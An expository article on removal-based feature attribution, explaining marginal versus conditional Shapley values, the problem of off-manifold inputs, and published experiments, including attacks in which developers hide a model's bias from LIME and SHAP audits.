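# Explaining models without unrealistic inputs: conditional sampling and generative baselines

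## Removing a feature from a model's input

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for a given input by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. The features can be columns of a table, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, regions of a photograph, or words in a sentence. Accurate scores can reveal that a model reaches correct answers using bad evidence. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but the attributions for one of its predictions pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

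Many attribution methods remove a feature, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 published methods built on this idea, including several of the most widely used. Removing the feature is the hard part, because setting it to zero or a random value often produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on such an input may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. The alternatives replace the feature with values that fit the rest of the input, such as a plausible weight for a person's height, or lawn in place of a dog in a photo.

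### What stands in for the missing value

A trained model is a function $f$ of a fixed list of features, so it has no output when a feature is missing. An image classifier for 224-by-224 colour pictures, for example, takes 150,528 numbers as input and cannot run on fewer. One solution is to train a separate model for every subset of the features. But $d$ features require $2^d$ models, and the resulting scores describe the whole collection rather than the one model the user already has and wants to understand. Most methods therefore keep the original model and replace the missing features with other values. In this literature, removal means any rule for treating a feature as absent that still lets the model run.

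Zero is the simplest stand-in for a removed feature and needs no data, but it is rarely neutral. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar, where zero is a strange way to represent an unknown value because a level of zero would be fatal. The meaning of zero can also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare two equivalent versions of a linear model, one coding men as 0 and the other as 1. With the all-zero input as the baseline (the reference input that represents absence), the same man's gender receives an attribution of 0 in the first version and −10 in the second.

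Replacing a feature with its average avoids that problem in a linear model, but the average of a yes-or-no feature is a value that no record contains.

In images, a region can also be blurred or replaced with noise. Blurring smooths away edges and texture, but Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove the region, because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels. Large, smooth objects such as mountains remain fairly visible after blurring. The noise can be random colours from the whole valid range or Gaussian noise centred on the original pixels, though the Gaussian noise also retains some information about those pixels.

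Another approach is to copy the missing values from a randomly chosen record in the data, run the model, and average the output over many such records. Values copied from the same record fit each other, but they may not fit the features that were kept. Conditional sampling addresses this by drawing the missing values from their distribution given the remaining features. For tabular data, this requires a statistical model of how the columns vary together. For images and text, a generative model can produce the missing part from the rest, a technique known as generative infill.

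Tall adults tend to be heavier, so a plot of height against weight for real adults shows a slanted cloud of points. A height of 195 cm and a weight of 45 kg are each fairly ordinary, but the combination lies well outside the cloud. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie, and inputs outside it, such as this one, are off-manifold.

With more features, the region that real data occupy can become very thin. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, describe this region by the constraints that real data satisfy. If a table contains height, weight and body mass index, the index is always the weight in kilograms divided by the square of the height in metres, so the data lie on a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional space. Someone 1.80 m tall who weighs 80 kg has an index of 24.7. If the weight is replaced with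 55 kg from another record and the index is left unchanged, the new record can't describe a real person, because the index should be 17. Frye and colleagues also show the effect on images of handwritten digits, where combining some pixels of one digit with pixels from others produces a jumble that no one would have written.

### Three choices in every method

Covert and colleagues show that a removal-based explanation method is fully specified by three choices: how to remove features, which model output to examine, and how to summarize the results in a form a person can read. The choices are independent, so any removal rule can go with any output and any summary. In their experiments, they combined the options into more than 60 new methods.

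Researchers often measure how removing a feature changes the model's prediction for a single input, such as the probability of one class. They can also measure the change in the model's loss, meaning its error against the true label, on one input or averaged over a dataset. A feature that pushes the model towards a wrong answer contributes positively to the probability of that answer but negatively to the model's accuracy.

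To summarize the effects of removing features, the method that needs the least computation removes each feature alone and records the change in the prediction. Other methods add one feature to an input with everything removed, search for a small set of features that is enough to preserve the prediction, or average over many combinations of features.

Occlusion, an early method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a grey square across an image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The grey square is close to zero in the network's input because preprocessing subtracts the average value of each pixel.

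LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, removes many parts of the input at once. It greys out random patches of similar pixels in an image, or drops random words from a text, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

The table compares these two with the permutation test and two forms of SHAP. The permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the model does. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

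| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Grey square | Probability of one class | Remove one region at a time |
| LIME, for images | Grey patches | Probability of one class | Coefficients of a linear model |
| Permutation test | Values from other records | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| SHAP, as defined | Values conditioned on the known features | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |
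| Kernel SHAP, a practical version | Values from other records | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |

### The Shapley value

The summary in the last two rows comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The task is to decide how much each employee should get, given the profit for every possible group of employees. Lloyd Shapley's answer was to pay each member their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", as he put it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967).

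In attribution the features are the players. A coalition is the set $S$ of features that the method treats as known while it removes the others. The value function $v(S)$ is the number assigned to that coalition, usually the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

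where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket holds the change in value when feature $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features arrive one by one in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So the formula averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

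Suppose a model uses an applicant's income and savings to estimate the probability that a bank will approve a loan. For one applicant, $v$ is 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.6 with income alone, 0.5 with savings alone, and 0.7 with both. Adding income first raises $v$ by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and adding it second raises $v$ by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Income's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.3. Savings raises $v$ by 0.3 when added first and 0.1 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two Shapley values add up to 0.5, which is the increase in $v$ from knowing neither feature to knowing both.

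Removing one feature at a time would have given 0.2 for income and 0.1 for savings, leaving 0.2 of the change unassigned because the two features partly duplicate each other. If they carried exactly the same information, removing either one alone might change nothing, and both would then score zero however much the model relied on them as a pair.

That the scores add up is the first of four axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them:

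- Efficiency: the scores sum to the value with all features known minus the value with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score under it is the sum of its scores under those two.

All four are statements about $v$, so they hold for any removal rule and don't help in choosing one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the uniqueness result does not determine the value function, which is often the most consequential choice.

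The formula is also expensive. It needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, more than a million of them for 20 features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about that point. Larger problems call for approximation, for example by sampling random orders of arrival. Kernel SHAP takes another route. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it covers every coalition, drops the penalty that keeps the linear model short, and weights each coalition by

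$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the linear model must match the value function on these two coalitions. In practice, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions.

### Two value functions

What remains is to define $v(S)$ for a real model. Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the removed features, now treated as random. The two most common definitions differ only in the distribution that supplies the removed features:

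$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x_{\bar S}\,\mid\,x_S)}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The marginal value function, also called interventional or off-manifold, replaces the removed features with values drawn from the data without regard to the known features, then averages the model's output over these draws. The conditional value function, also called observational or on-manifold, instead draws the removed features from their distribution given the known ones. Both functions equal the model's average output over the data when no feature is known, and $f(x)$ when every feature is known.

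The conditional distribution $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$ and the marginal distribution $p(x_{\bar S})$ are the same if the features are independent, as they would be if knowing someone's height gave no information about their weight. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version and present the marginal one as an approximation that assumes independence. They then add the assumption that the model is linear, in which case averaging its output over the removed features gives the same result as setting those features to their means.

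A toy example shows how far apart the two can be when the features are dependent. Suppose that half the people in a population are short and light and the other half are tall and heavy. A model of some health risk returns 0.1 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. It would return 0.3 for a tall, light person and 0.9 for a short, heavy one, if there were any. For someone tall and heavy, the value functions and the Shapley values that follow from them are:

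| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $v$ with height known | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $v$ with weight known | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| $v$ with both known | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of height | 0 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value of weight | 0.3 | 0.15 |

When height is known, the marginal version averages the model's outputs for light and heavy people, (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5. Everyone tall in this population is heavy, so the conditional version returns 0.7. Both columns use the same model, person and Shapley formula. The scores differ only because the marginal version uses 0.3 and 0.9, the model's outputs for two kinds of people who do not exist in the data.

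## What goes wrong when a model is queried on unrealistic inputs

Training does little to make a model's outputs sensible on inputs that never occur, such as the tall, light people in the height and weight example. It fits the model to existing records, and where there are none, the output is whatever the fitted formula gives. Two models can therefore agree on every real input and still get different explanations if the explanation method queries them on unrealistic ones.

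### Two models that agree on all real data

Suppose two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal and are 1 half the time, so the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1). Model $f$ outputs $x_1$. Model $h$ does the same, except that it outputs 4 on (0,1). Because that input never occurs, no test on real data could distinguish the two models. Both output 1 on (1,1), and the table shows the explanation of that output under each value function.

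| | $f$, marginal | $h$, marginal | $f$ or $h$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The two marginal columns differ in $v$ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal version then keeps $x_2 = 1$ and draws $x_1$ from the whole dataset, so half the time it runs the model on (0,1). Model $f$ returns 0 there and $h$ returns 4, which gives averages of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. For $h$, adding $x_1$ first raises $v$ by 0.5, but adding it second lowers $v$ by 1.5, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of the two changes, −0.5. The conditional version never runs either model on (0,1), because $x_1$ has to be 1 whenever $x_2$ is.

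If $h$ returned a number $c$ on (0,1) instead, the marginal scores would be $0.5 - c/4$ for $x_1$ and $c/4$ for $x_2$. Whoever builds the model can therefore produce any pair of scores that adds up to 0.5 without changing any prediction on real data.

Real data seldom rule out a combination completely. Suppose (0,1) appears once in 1,000 records. Given $x_2 = 1$, the conditional average for $h$ rises from 1 to only about 1.006, because (0,1) is a tiny share of those records. The marginal average stays at about 2.5.

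Frye and colleagues show that the problem is general. Real records satisfy constraints, such as the formula linking body mass index to height and weight, and each constraint can be written as an expression that equals zero on real data. Adding that expression to any of the model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its output on any real record. If the data have $n$ features but vary in only $d$ directions, there are $n - d$ constraints, and each can be added to any of the $n$ inputs. Every model therefore belongs to a family with $n(n-d)$ dimensions whose members all give the same outputs on real data. Conditional Shapley values are the same across the family, but marginal ones can differ.

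Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that the conditional Shapley values of two models differ by no more than the models' outputs do, with both differences measured as root-mean-square averages over the data. For marginal values, no such bound exists if the features depend on each other strongly enough. Because the bound for conditional values applies only on average, scores for a few unusual inputs can still differ a lot. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that an adversary can manipulate conditional values too, by changing the model where data are sparse.

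### Why shuffling a column forces extrapolation

The output of 4 was an arbitrary choice, and a trained model might behave reasonably on inputs like (0,1). Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain why flexible models often don't. They mainly criticize the permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time. If two features are strongly correlated, shuffling one pairs its large values with small values of the other. The training data has few or no records near such combinations, so the model has to extrapolate. In a model that uses both gender and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

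To measure the effect, they generated data from a linear formula with ten features, so the correct ranking was known. Features $x_1$ to $x_5$ had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 records at a time. When the features were independent, the permutation test ranked them correctly for every type of model. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for linear regression, but for forests and neural networks the test ranked those two features above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

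The source of the error is easier to see in a simpler case, in which Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on two correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and only $x_1$ affected the outcome. A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training records in a box. Because the features are correlated, the records lie along a diagonal band and leave two corners of the input space empty. A box that reaches into an empty corner contains only records from one end of the band or the other. Some trees therefore base their predictions there on records with a similar $x_1$ and others on records with a similar $x_2$, so the forest's prediction in the corners depends on both features. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many test records into those corners and changes their predictions, which makes $x_2$ look important even though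 it doesn't affect the outcome.

Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same kind of data, and the networks' predictions varied much more away from the band than along it. This variation also adds to the measured importance.

Linear regression avoids this error because the true relationship is a straight line, so the fitted formula remains correct in the empty corners. Shuffling is also harmless for the true formula, so the error comes from how flexible models predict where they have no data. In a variant of the ten-feature experiment, the inflated ranking disappeared in larger datasets when the correlation was weak, and shrank when it was strong.

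### An experiment with a known answer

Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on a problem where the right explanation was known. They generated datasets of 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. These records are outliers because their first five features disagree with the rest, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five highest scores.

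About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and about two thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

The marginal version went wrong because it created new outliers. When it combines features from a record with a hidden value of 0 and a record with a hidden value of 1, it produces the kind of mixture the detector is meant to find. The detector's outputs on these spliced records were very different from its outputs on real ones, even when the known features included none of the five odd ones.

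The test puts marginal values at a disadvantage because an outlier detector is designed to react to unusual combinations. It also favors conditional values, because the researchers knew the formula behind the data and could sample from the exact conditional distribution. In practice, that distribution has to be estimated.

### Hiding what a model relies on

If a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can change its explanation, a developer can use that behaviour to hide something. For example, a model can ignore a table's column for sex and still treat men and women differently if another column distinguishes husbands from wives.

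Frye and colleagues tried this with data on 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which it did with 85% accuracy. Then they trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched only the person's recorded sex. The retrained network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the records. Averaged over the data, however, the marginal Shapley value of sex was now zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

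A score of zero is defensible if the question is whether the network responds to that column, but it misleads an auditor who wants to know whether the network still treats men and women differently.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a deception that is harder to defend. They imagine a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier, and a regulator who can query it but not look inside. The company combines three components:

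- a biased classifier, which decides purely on a sensitive attribute such as race
- a harmless classifier, which decides on something unrelated to that attribute
- a detector, which guesses whether an input is a real record or one made by an explanation method.

Real records go to the biased classifier, and all other inputs go to the harmless one. LIME and Kernel SHAP compute their scores largely from altered records, so they mostly explain the harmless classifier.

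The detector is easy to build. Slack and colleagues altered real records the way LIME or SHAP would, then trained an ordinary random forest to tell the altered records from the originals. They tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida and their predicted risk of reoffending; a dataset on crime in 1,994 US communities; and a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack kept the sensitive attribute from ranking as the most important feature, and how often the disguised classifier made the same decision as the biased one. The harmless classifier used a single feature in these runs.

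| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 after it. The coefficient of an invented feature unrelated to race went from 0 to 0.42.

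The attack worked less well on SHAP than on LIME. The version aimed at SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of the biased classifier's decisions, which removed some of the bias it was meant to hide. When the harmless classifier used two features instead of one, the attack kept race from being ranked as the most important feature for only 67% of the COMPAS defendants. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's efficiency axiom, which tends to spread credit over several features. The attack also depends on a detector that can tell altered records from real ones. When the detector could not do this, both methods ranked race first.

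### Models that nobody has tampered with

These experiments show that marginal explanations can depend on behaviour that never occurs on real data. They give little evidence of how often that matters for ordinary models, because the researchers either chose data to expose the problem or trained the model to produce misleading explanations.

One of the most extreme examples from an ordinary model is a linear regression for Boston house prices in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). The regression included products of pairs of features and predicted the prices of unseen houses better than the researchers' neural network or random forest did. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, compared with an average house value of about 22.5, SHAP gave the property tax rate a score of 448. SHAP computed that score by running the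 model on altered versions of the house, and some of the predicted prices were as low as −1,000. However, the researchers found that extrapolation had little effect overall on the neural network and the random forest trained on the same data.

Frye and colleagues found a milder failure in a neural network that estimated whether abalone, a type of shellfish, were older or younger than the median age. Seven of its eight features were lengths and weights, which are closely correlated. Averaged over the data, each feature's Shapley value should be its share of the model's accuracy. One of the marginal Shapley values was strongly negative, as if the feature made the network less accurate, while the conditional values were all positive.

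The effect can also be confined to a few features. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) studies a model of French motor insurance claims. Its inputs include the driver's age and a bonus-malus score, which starts at 100 and falls over years of driving without accidents, so very young drivers rarely have a score near 50. Rozenfeld computed marginal Shapley values with replacement values from all drivers, then with replacement values only from drivers of the same age. The attributions for the bonus-malus score changed considerably, while those for the other features compared barely changed. Part of the change is not due to extrapolation, however, because attributions relative to drivers of the same age measure something different from attributions relative to all drivers.

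Similar care is needed when two models' attributions disagree. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two kinds of boosted decision trees on synthetic data in which one feature was almost a copy of another. The models made similar predictions, but their marginal attributions for the two features differed about twice as much as the predictions did. One model ignored the near-copy and the other relied on it heavily, so the attributions reflected a real difference between the models. On real data about credit card defaults, where the features depended on each other less, the disagreement was smaller.

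Borgonovo and colleagues checked more directly, by comparing a model's predictions on altered records with its predictions on real ones. When they shuffled one column, their linear regression produced a long tail of extreme predictions. A random forest would pass this check more easily, because it averages outcomes from its training data and cannot predict anything outside their range. Even so, the permutation test ranked features wrongly for the random forests that Hooker and Mentch studied.

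## What the conditional expectation measures, and whether it explains the model

Conditional sampling keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to features that the model never uses. Critics of conditional Shapley values see this as a basic error. Defenders think a score should reflect what a feature reveals about the model's output, even if the model doesn't use it.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

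Suppose two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, agree in 90% of records, and each equals 1 in half of the records. The inputs (1,1) and (0,0) then make up 45% of the data each, and (1,0) and (0,1) make up 5% each. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. All four inputs occur in the data, so the result does not depend on extrapolation.

For the input (1,1), the two value functions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal version draws $x_1$ from the whole dataset, where half the records have $x_1 = 1$, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version draws $x_1$ only from the records with $x_2 = 1$. Of those, 90% have $x_1 = 1$, so the average output is 0.9.

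| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 | (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 |

The last two rows average over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under the conditional version, the ignored feature gets 0.2 of the total 0.5. On the input (1,0) it gets −0.2, because $x_2 = 0$ makes it more likely that $x_1$ is also 0.

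If the features agree in a share $q$ of the records, the conditional score of $x_2$ on (1,1) is $(q - 0.5)/2$. It is zero when the features are independent and rises to 0.25 when they always agree, at which point both features get the same score. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the corresponding formula for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$, then

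$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Big(x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}\Big) + \frac{\rho\beta_2 x_1}{2}.$$

Setting $\beta_1$ to zero removes the first feature from the model, but the second term of its score remains.

The conditional expectation is the best guess at the model's output, in terms of squared error, for someone who knows only the features in $S$ and how the features usually go together. A feature's conditional Shapley value is the average change in that guess when the person learns the feature. Learning that $x_2$ is 1 moves the guess from 0.5 to 0.9 if $x_1$ is still unknown, and doesn't move it if $x_1$ is already known. The average of these two changes, 0.2, correctly measures how informative $x_2$ is about the output. People disagree about whether that counts as explaining the model.

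### Setting an input or learning a value

A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but pushing its needle down does not make it rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ to mean that someone sets $X$ to $x$, rather than observing that it has that value.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that attribution is about setting values. They separate a person's real attributes from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The attributes may influence each other in complicated ways, but the numbers are the only causes of the output. Changing one of them leaves the others as they were, so the removed inputs should come from their usual joint distribution, without regard to the known ones:

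$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee had the relationship backwards when they defined SHAP with the conditional version and treated the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

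The argument is sound for the question of how the output would change if someone edited the input. Answering that question doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the world. But the argument allows edits that produce impossible records, and it doesn't make the model's outputs on those records any more meaningful.

The experiments in the same paper add little. They use linear models, with $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score for a feature with coefficient $\alpha_j$. The marginal scores came closer to this than the conditional ones, both on simulated data and on features from smartphone motion recordings. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal scores could differ from it only through sampling error.

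### The dispute over the Dummy axiom

The Dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. In the example, $x_2$ raises the conditional $v$ from 0.5 to 0.9 when it is added first, so its score of 0.2 doesn't break the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the axiom should apply to the model. In their version, a feature must get zero if changing it never changes $f$, whatever values the other features have. Marginal Shapley values satisfy this stronger axiom, but conditional ones don't.

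Their own example makes the failure look worse. A dataset contains one very rare record, $(x, y) = (5, 5)$, and the other records are split evenly between $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The model outputs $y^2$, so it returns 25 for the rare record and about 2.5 on average. No other record contains a 5, so either feature alone identifies the rare record. Whichever feature is added first therefore receives the whole difference of 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25, although the model ignores $x$.

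Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. Some of that credit may come from the way they estimated the conditional distribution. They averaged the model's output over patients with exactly the same values as the patient being explained, and few patients match exactly on a continuous measurement such as blood pressure. If a patient shares no values with any other patient, this method gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Averaging over near matches reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how near a match had to be. Estimation error can't explain the 0.2 in the two-feature example, because that score was calculated from the exact distribution.

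They also report that linearity can fail, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the scores for each. In their example, the scores differ because they explain each model using only the feature it uses, but explain the sum using both features. The conditional scores do add up if every explanation includes both features. The problem still matters in practice for an ensemble of decision trees, where each tree may use different features.

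Applying every axiom to $f$ would rule out marginal values as well. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the first is 2 in 90% of records while the second is 2 in 10%. On the input (2,2), marginal and conditional values both give the first feature 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats the features identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find the scores reasonable, since 2 is close to the first feature's average and far from the second's. So even two of the main critics of conditional values disagree about which axioms should apply to the model. The case for the stronger Dummy axiom depends on the aim of describing the function.

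### Two senses of faithfulness

Frye and colleagues instead want to credit each feature for the information it carries, and they think two models that agree on all real data should get the same explanation.

That requirement conflicts with the stronger Dummy axiom. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agreed, a model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs $x_2$ would give the same output on every record. If the scores for the input (1,1) must add up to 0.5, the Dummy axiom requires (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second. Frye and colleagues require the same scores for both models. No attribution method can meet both requirements and also keep the scores adding up to 0.5, so any compromise value function has to give up one of these three properties.

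An attribution can therefore be faithful to the function, so that an input the function ignores gets a score of zero, or to the model's behaviour on the data, so that models that behave the same on the data get the same scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

The agreement argument is weaker when the features are only strongly correlated. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in 90% of records, the model that outputs $x_1$ and the one that outputs $x_2$ differ on one record in ten, and someone could find out from ordinary data which feature each one uses. The conditional scores on (1,1) are (0.3, 0.2) for the first model and (0.2, 0.3) for the second, so they reflect the difference. But each model's ignored feature still gets 0.2, and the requirement that matching models get matching explanations doesn't justify that credit, because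 these models don't match. The credit follows only from the further view that attributions should measure information.

### The limit of a perfect model

Frye and colleagues show where that view leads for a very good classifier. Suppose the model's predicted probability of a label $y$ equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$. The conditional value function then becomes

$$v(S) = \int p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} = p(y \mid x_S).$$

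The integral averages the true probability of $y$ over the unknown features, which leaves the probability of $y$ given the known ones. The model no longer appears in the result, so a feature's score depends only on how well it predicts the label, alone and in combination with the others.

They tested this on survey data about drug use. A random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. The researchers computed the forest's conditional Shapley values, then trained a separate forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of the features and used the Shapley formula to divide the accuracy of those forests among the features. The two sets of scores agreed. Training a forest on every subset measures how well the features can predict LSD use, so the conditional scores of the single forest measured much the same thing.

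This is useful to a researcher who wants to know which drugs go together with LSD, but less so to an engineer who wants to know which columns the forest uses. Conditional scores still depend partly on the model. If the true label in the two-feature example were $x_2$, a perfect model would get conditional scores of (0.2, 0.3) on the input (1,1), while the model that mistakenly outputs $x_1$ would still get (0.3, 0.2).

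### Letting the task decide

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general. They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about relationships in the data.

To show the difference, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The index had a marginal Shapley value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Adding it to the list of features being scored also made the other features' conditional scores smaller. So conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the model stays the same. Crediting a feature that a model doesn't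 use can help an auditor who suspects it is using a sensitive attribute through other columns.

To test the marginal version, Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. As with the linear models of Janzing and colleagues, this result was nearly guaranteed, because the log odds are a linear function of the features and the marginal score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The test confirms that marginal values are right for predicting the effect of editing an input. It doesn't show how a real applicant's risk would change, since someone who pays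 off a loan may change several other entries on the form at the same time.

Conditional values were better than marginal values at finding the features that really determine an outcome, which is the aim in biological research. The explained model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. If it keeps the wrong one, marginal values give that feature all the credit, while conditional values spread the credit over the group. Marginal values recovered more of the true features when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Changing the model can therefore provide some of the benefit of changing the value function.

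### Is the conditional version causally unsound?

Rozenfeld rejects the idea that the choice depends on the task, and argues that conditional values treat correlation as causation. He considers two possible causal stories, and in each he credits the cause with everything that follows from it. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the 90% example, $x_1$ comes first and gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which leaves nothing for $x_2$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_2$ comes first and gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for $x_1$. Averaging over the two stories gives 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, which are the conditional Shapley values.

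Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version assumes causal links in both directions between every pair of correlated features, including pairs that merely share a cause. The marginal version has only practical problems, such as sparse data and poor extrapolation.

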